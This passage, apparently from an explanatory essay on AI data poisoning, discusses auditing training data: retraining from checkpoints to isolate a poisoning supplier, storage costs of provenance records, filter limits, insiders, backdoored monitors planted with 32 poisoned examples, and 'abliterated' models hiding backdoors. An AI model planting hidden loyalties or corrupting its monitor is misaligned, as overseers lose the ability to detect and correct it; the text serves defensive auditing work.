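Comparing checkpoints narrows the search to one stage of training, and retraining can then test individual sources. The investigator returns to the last checkpoint before that stage, leaves out one supplier's data and repeats the training. If the bias disappears, the supplier's data were necessary for it. CodeTracer's developers obtained good evidence of this kind by removing the files they had flagged.

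With many suppliers, she could remove the data from half of them at a time. If only one of 16 suppliers were responsible, four rounds would find it, because each would halve the number of suspects. But this would fail, as owner-by-owner unlearning did, if two suppliers had each provided enough poison to cause the misbehaviour alone.

She could avoid this problem by also running the test in reverse, training one copy on the data from each half of the suppliers. If both copies become biased, each half must include at least one supplier whose data can cause the bias. A bias that depends on data from both halves would appear in neither copy, so she would need both tests.

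Chance can also mislead her. Two copies of a model that differ only in their random seeds can behave quite differently, as they did in the UK AI Security Institute's experiments, so a single retrained model might show less bias for reasons unrelated to the missing data. With three runs using the supplier's data and three without, there are 20 ways to divide the results into two groups of three. If the supplier's data made no difference, the chance that the three most biased runs would all be ones that used it is 1 in 20. With four runs of each kind, the chance falls to 1 in 70.

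Banerjee and Aarne warn that auditors who cannot reproduce a training run may struggle to rule out deliberate tampering. They suggest that recording the random seeds and the data used at each step would help, and they call for more research on making training exactly repeatable.

If retraining works, it also repairs the model, but it provides no evidence of motive. If the suspected data came from another model, the investigator could also run the test with a different base model or generate new answers with the original teacher model.

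### The cost of keeping everything

Developers may object that they cannot afford to record everything in pretraining. For a hypothetical model with 5 trillion parameters and 100 trillion tokens of training text, which Banerjee and Aarne use as an example, the text would take up about 400 terabytes at four bytes per token. One copy of the weights would take up about 10 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so all the text would need only as much space as 40 copies of the model. If training took 100,000 steps, saving the weights at every step would require

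100,000 × 10 terabytes = 1 million terabytes

Banerjee and Aarne would ideally save a snapshot at every training step, but they admit that storage would be a major bottleneck. By this estimate, storage is only a weak objection to recording the data, so a developer could save all the text, with its order and sources, and keep the weights only at the end of each stage and at occasional points in between.

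Retraining is a more serious problem. A company can repeat a short fine-tuning stage several times, but it can't pretrain a large model again whenever someone suspects a website. It could test the suspected text on a smaller model, but that model might not show the effect, since the poison in *Winter Soldier* worked better on larger models. Restarting from a late checkpoint would save little computation if the suspected pages had been spread over the whole run.

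A developer might prefer to spend the money on better filters, but filters cannot replace the record. Banerjee and Aarne illustrate this with a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text. To get 250 documents past it, the number that was enough in the Alan Turing Institute's joint study, an attacker would have to supply 250,000. At that study's average length of 1,680 tokens, they would contain

250,000 × 1,680 = 420 million tokens

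That is only 0.00042% of the hypothetical model's training text. But an attacker who has to place 250,000 documents will probably leave more traces than one who places 250, so the filter would still help an investigator, though only if the developer has kept a record of the documents' sources.

### Insiders and innocent carriers

A tamper-proof record is less convincing if the attacker helps to run it. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* predicts that several states will have covert insiders at leading AI companies by the time AI automates AI research. Executives may also be able to approve exceptions for themselves. Attackers can also target the defences. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a model that screens conversations for harmful content.

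The agenda's answer is "zero-trust governance", under which nobody, including executives, gets access to the training process just because of their position. The agenda also recommends getting monitoring tools from an independent source, so that one attacker is less likely to control both the model and its monitor. A developer could also give an outside organisation copies of the hashes during training. An insider who later changed the record would then have to change the outside copies too to avoid detection.

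These measures mainly protect entries after somebody has made them. An insider could still record a false source when the data arrive, or persuade a colleague to approve them. The second approver would at least be a witness, and the investigator could compare the entry with invoices, emails and the supplier's files.

An accurate record can also lead to an innocent person. A contractor might use a popular open model to write training examples without knowing that someone had altered it. Harabor and colleagues count over 9,000 models on the Hugging Face website with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed their tendency to refuse requests. Most come from individuals, and some have millions of downloads. A backdoor added at the same time would be hard to notice because everyone already expects the weights to differ from the original.

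The developer can respond by asking suppliers for the history of their models as well as their data. Banerjee and Aarne want suppliers to be able to prove where their data came from, for example with a record of everyone who handled the data, but they say this needs more research. Suppliers would still be unable to trace the history back past any public model whose makers had kept no such record.

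They also advise developers to be especially careful with data written by the model they are training, on the grounds that subliminal learning works only between models with the same base. This advice is too narrow because Phantom Transfer passed preferences between model families, so data written by an unrelated model need the same care.

The developer should be slow to punish the person a record names, because that person may have passed on poison unknowingly or been framed by the attacker. A supplier who expects to lose the contract over an honest mistake also has a reason to hide it. The developer could stop using the data immediately and wait for evidence of intent before deciding what to do about the supplier.

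### Written reasons

The record's greatest weakness is that it can show where data came from without showing why someone added or removed it. A developer could reduce this problem by asking everyone who adds or removes data to write a short explanation at the time, before they know which choices an investigator will question.

Suppose the contractor who chose the purchasing examples wrote that he took them from the year when the storage company had the best prices because only that year had complete data. The investigator can check this. If the contractor had complete data for all five years, his explanation was false, and he would have to explain both the false statement and the biased examples. He might have been careless or misinformed, but a false reason for a choice that benefited one company is stronger evidence of intent than the choice alone.

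She could also look for inconsistencies. If the contractor usually took examples from several years and gave a special reason only in this case, she would want to know what had changed. If he had always used the latest complete year, and had done so again here, she would learn very little from his choice.

These checks would add paperwork to every data change, and people in a hurry would probably write vague reasons such as "more examples". A developer might ask for reasons only when a change is large or departs from normal practice. There appears to be no published test of whether written reasons help to separate sabotage from accidents, though organisers could easily add them to Davidson's exercise. Written reasons would be least useful against a saboteur who waits for a choice with a true, ordinary explanation and then gives that explanation.
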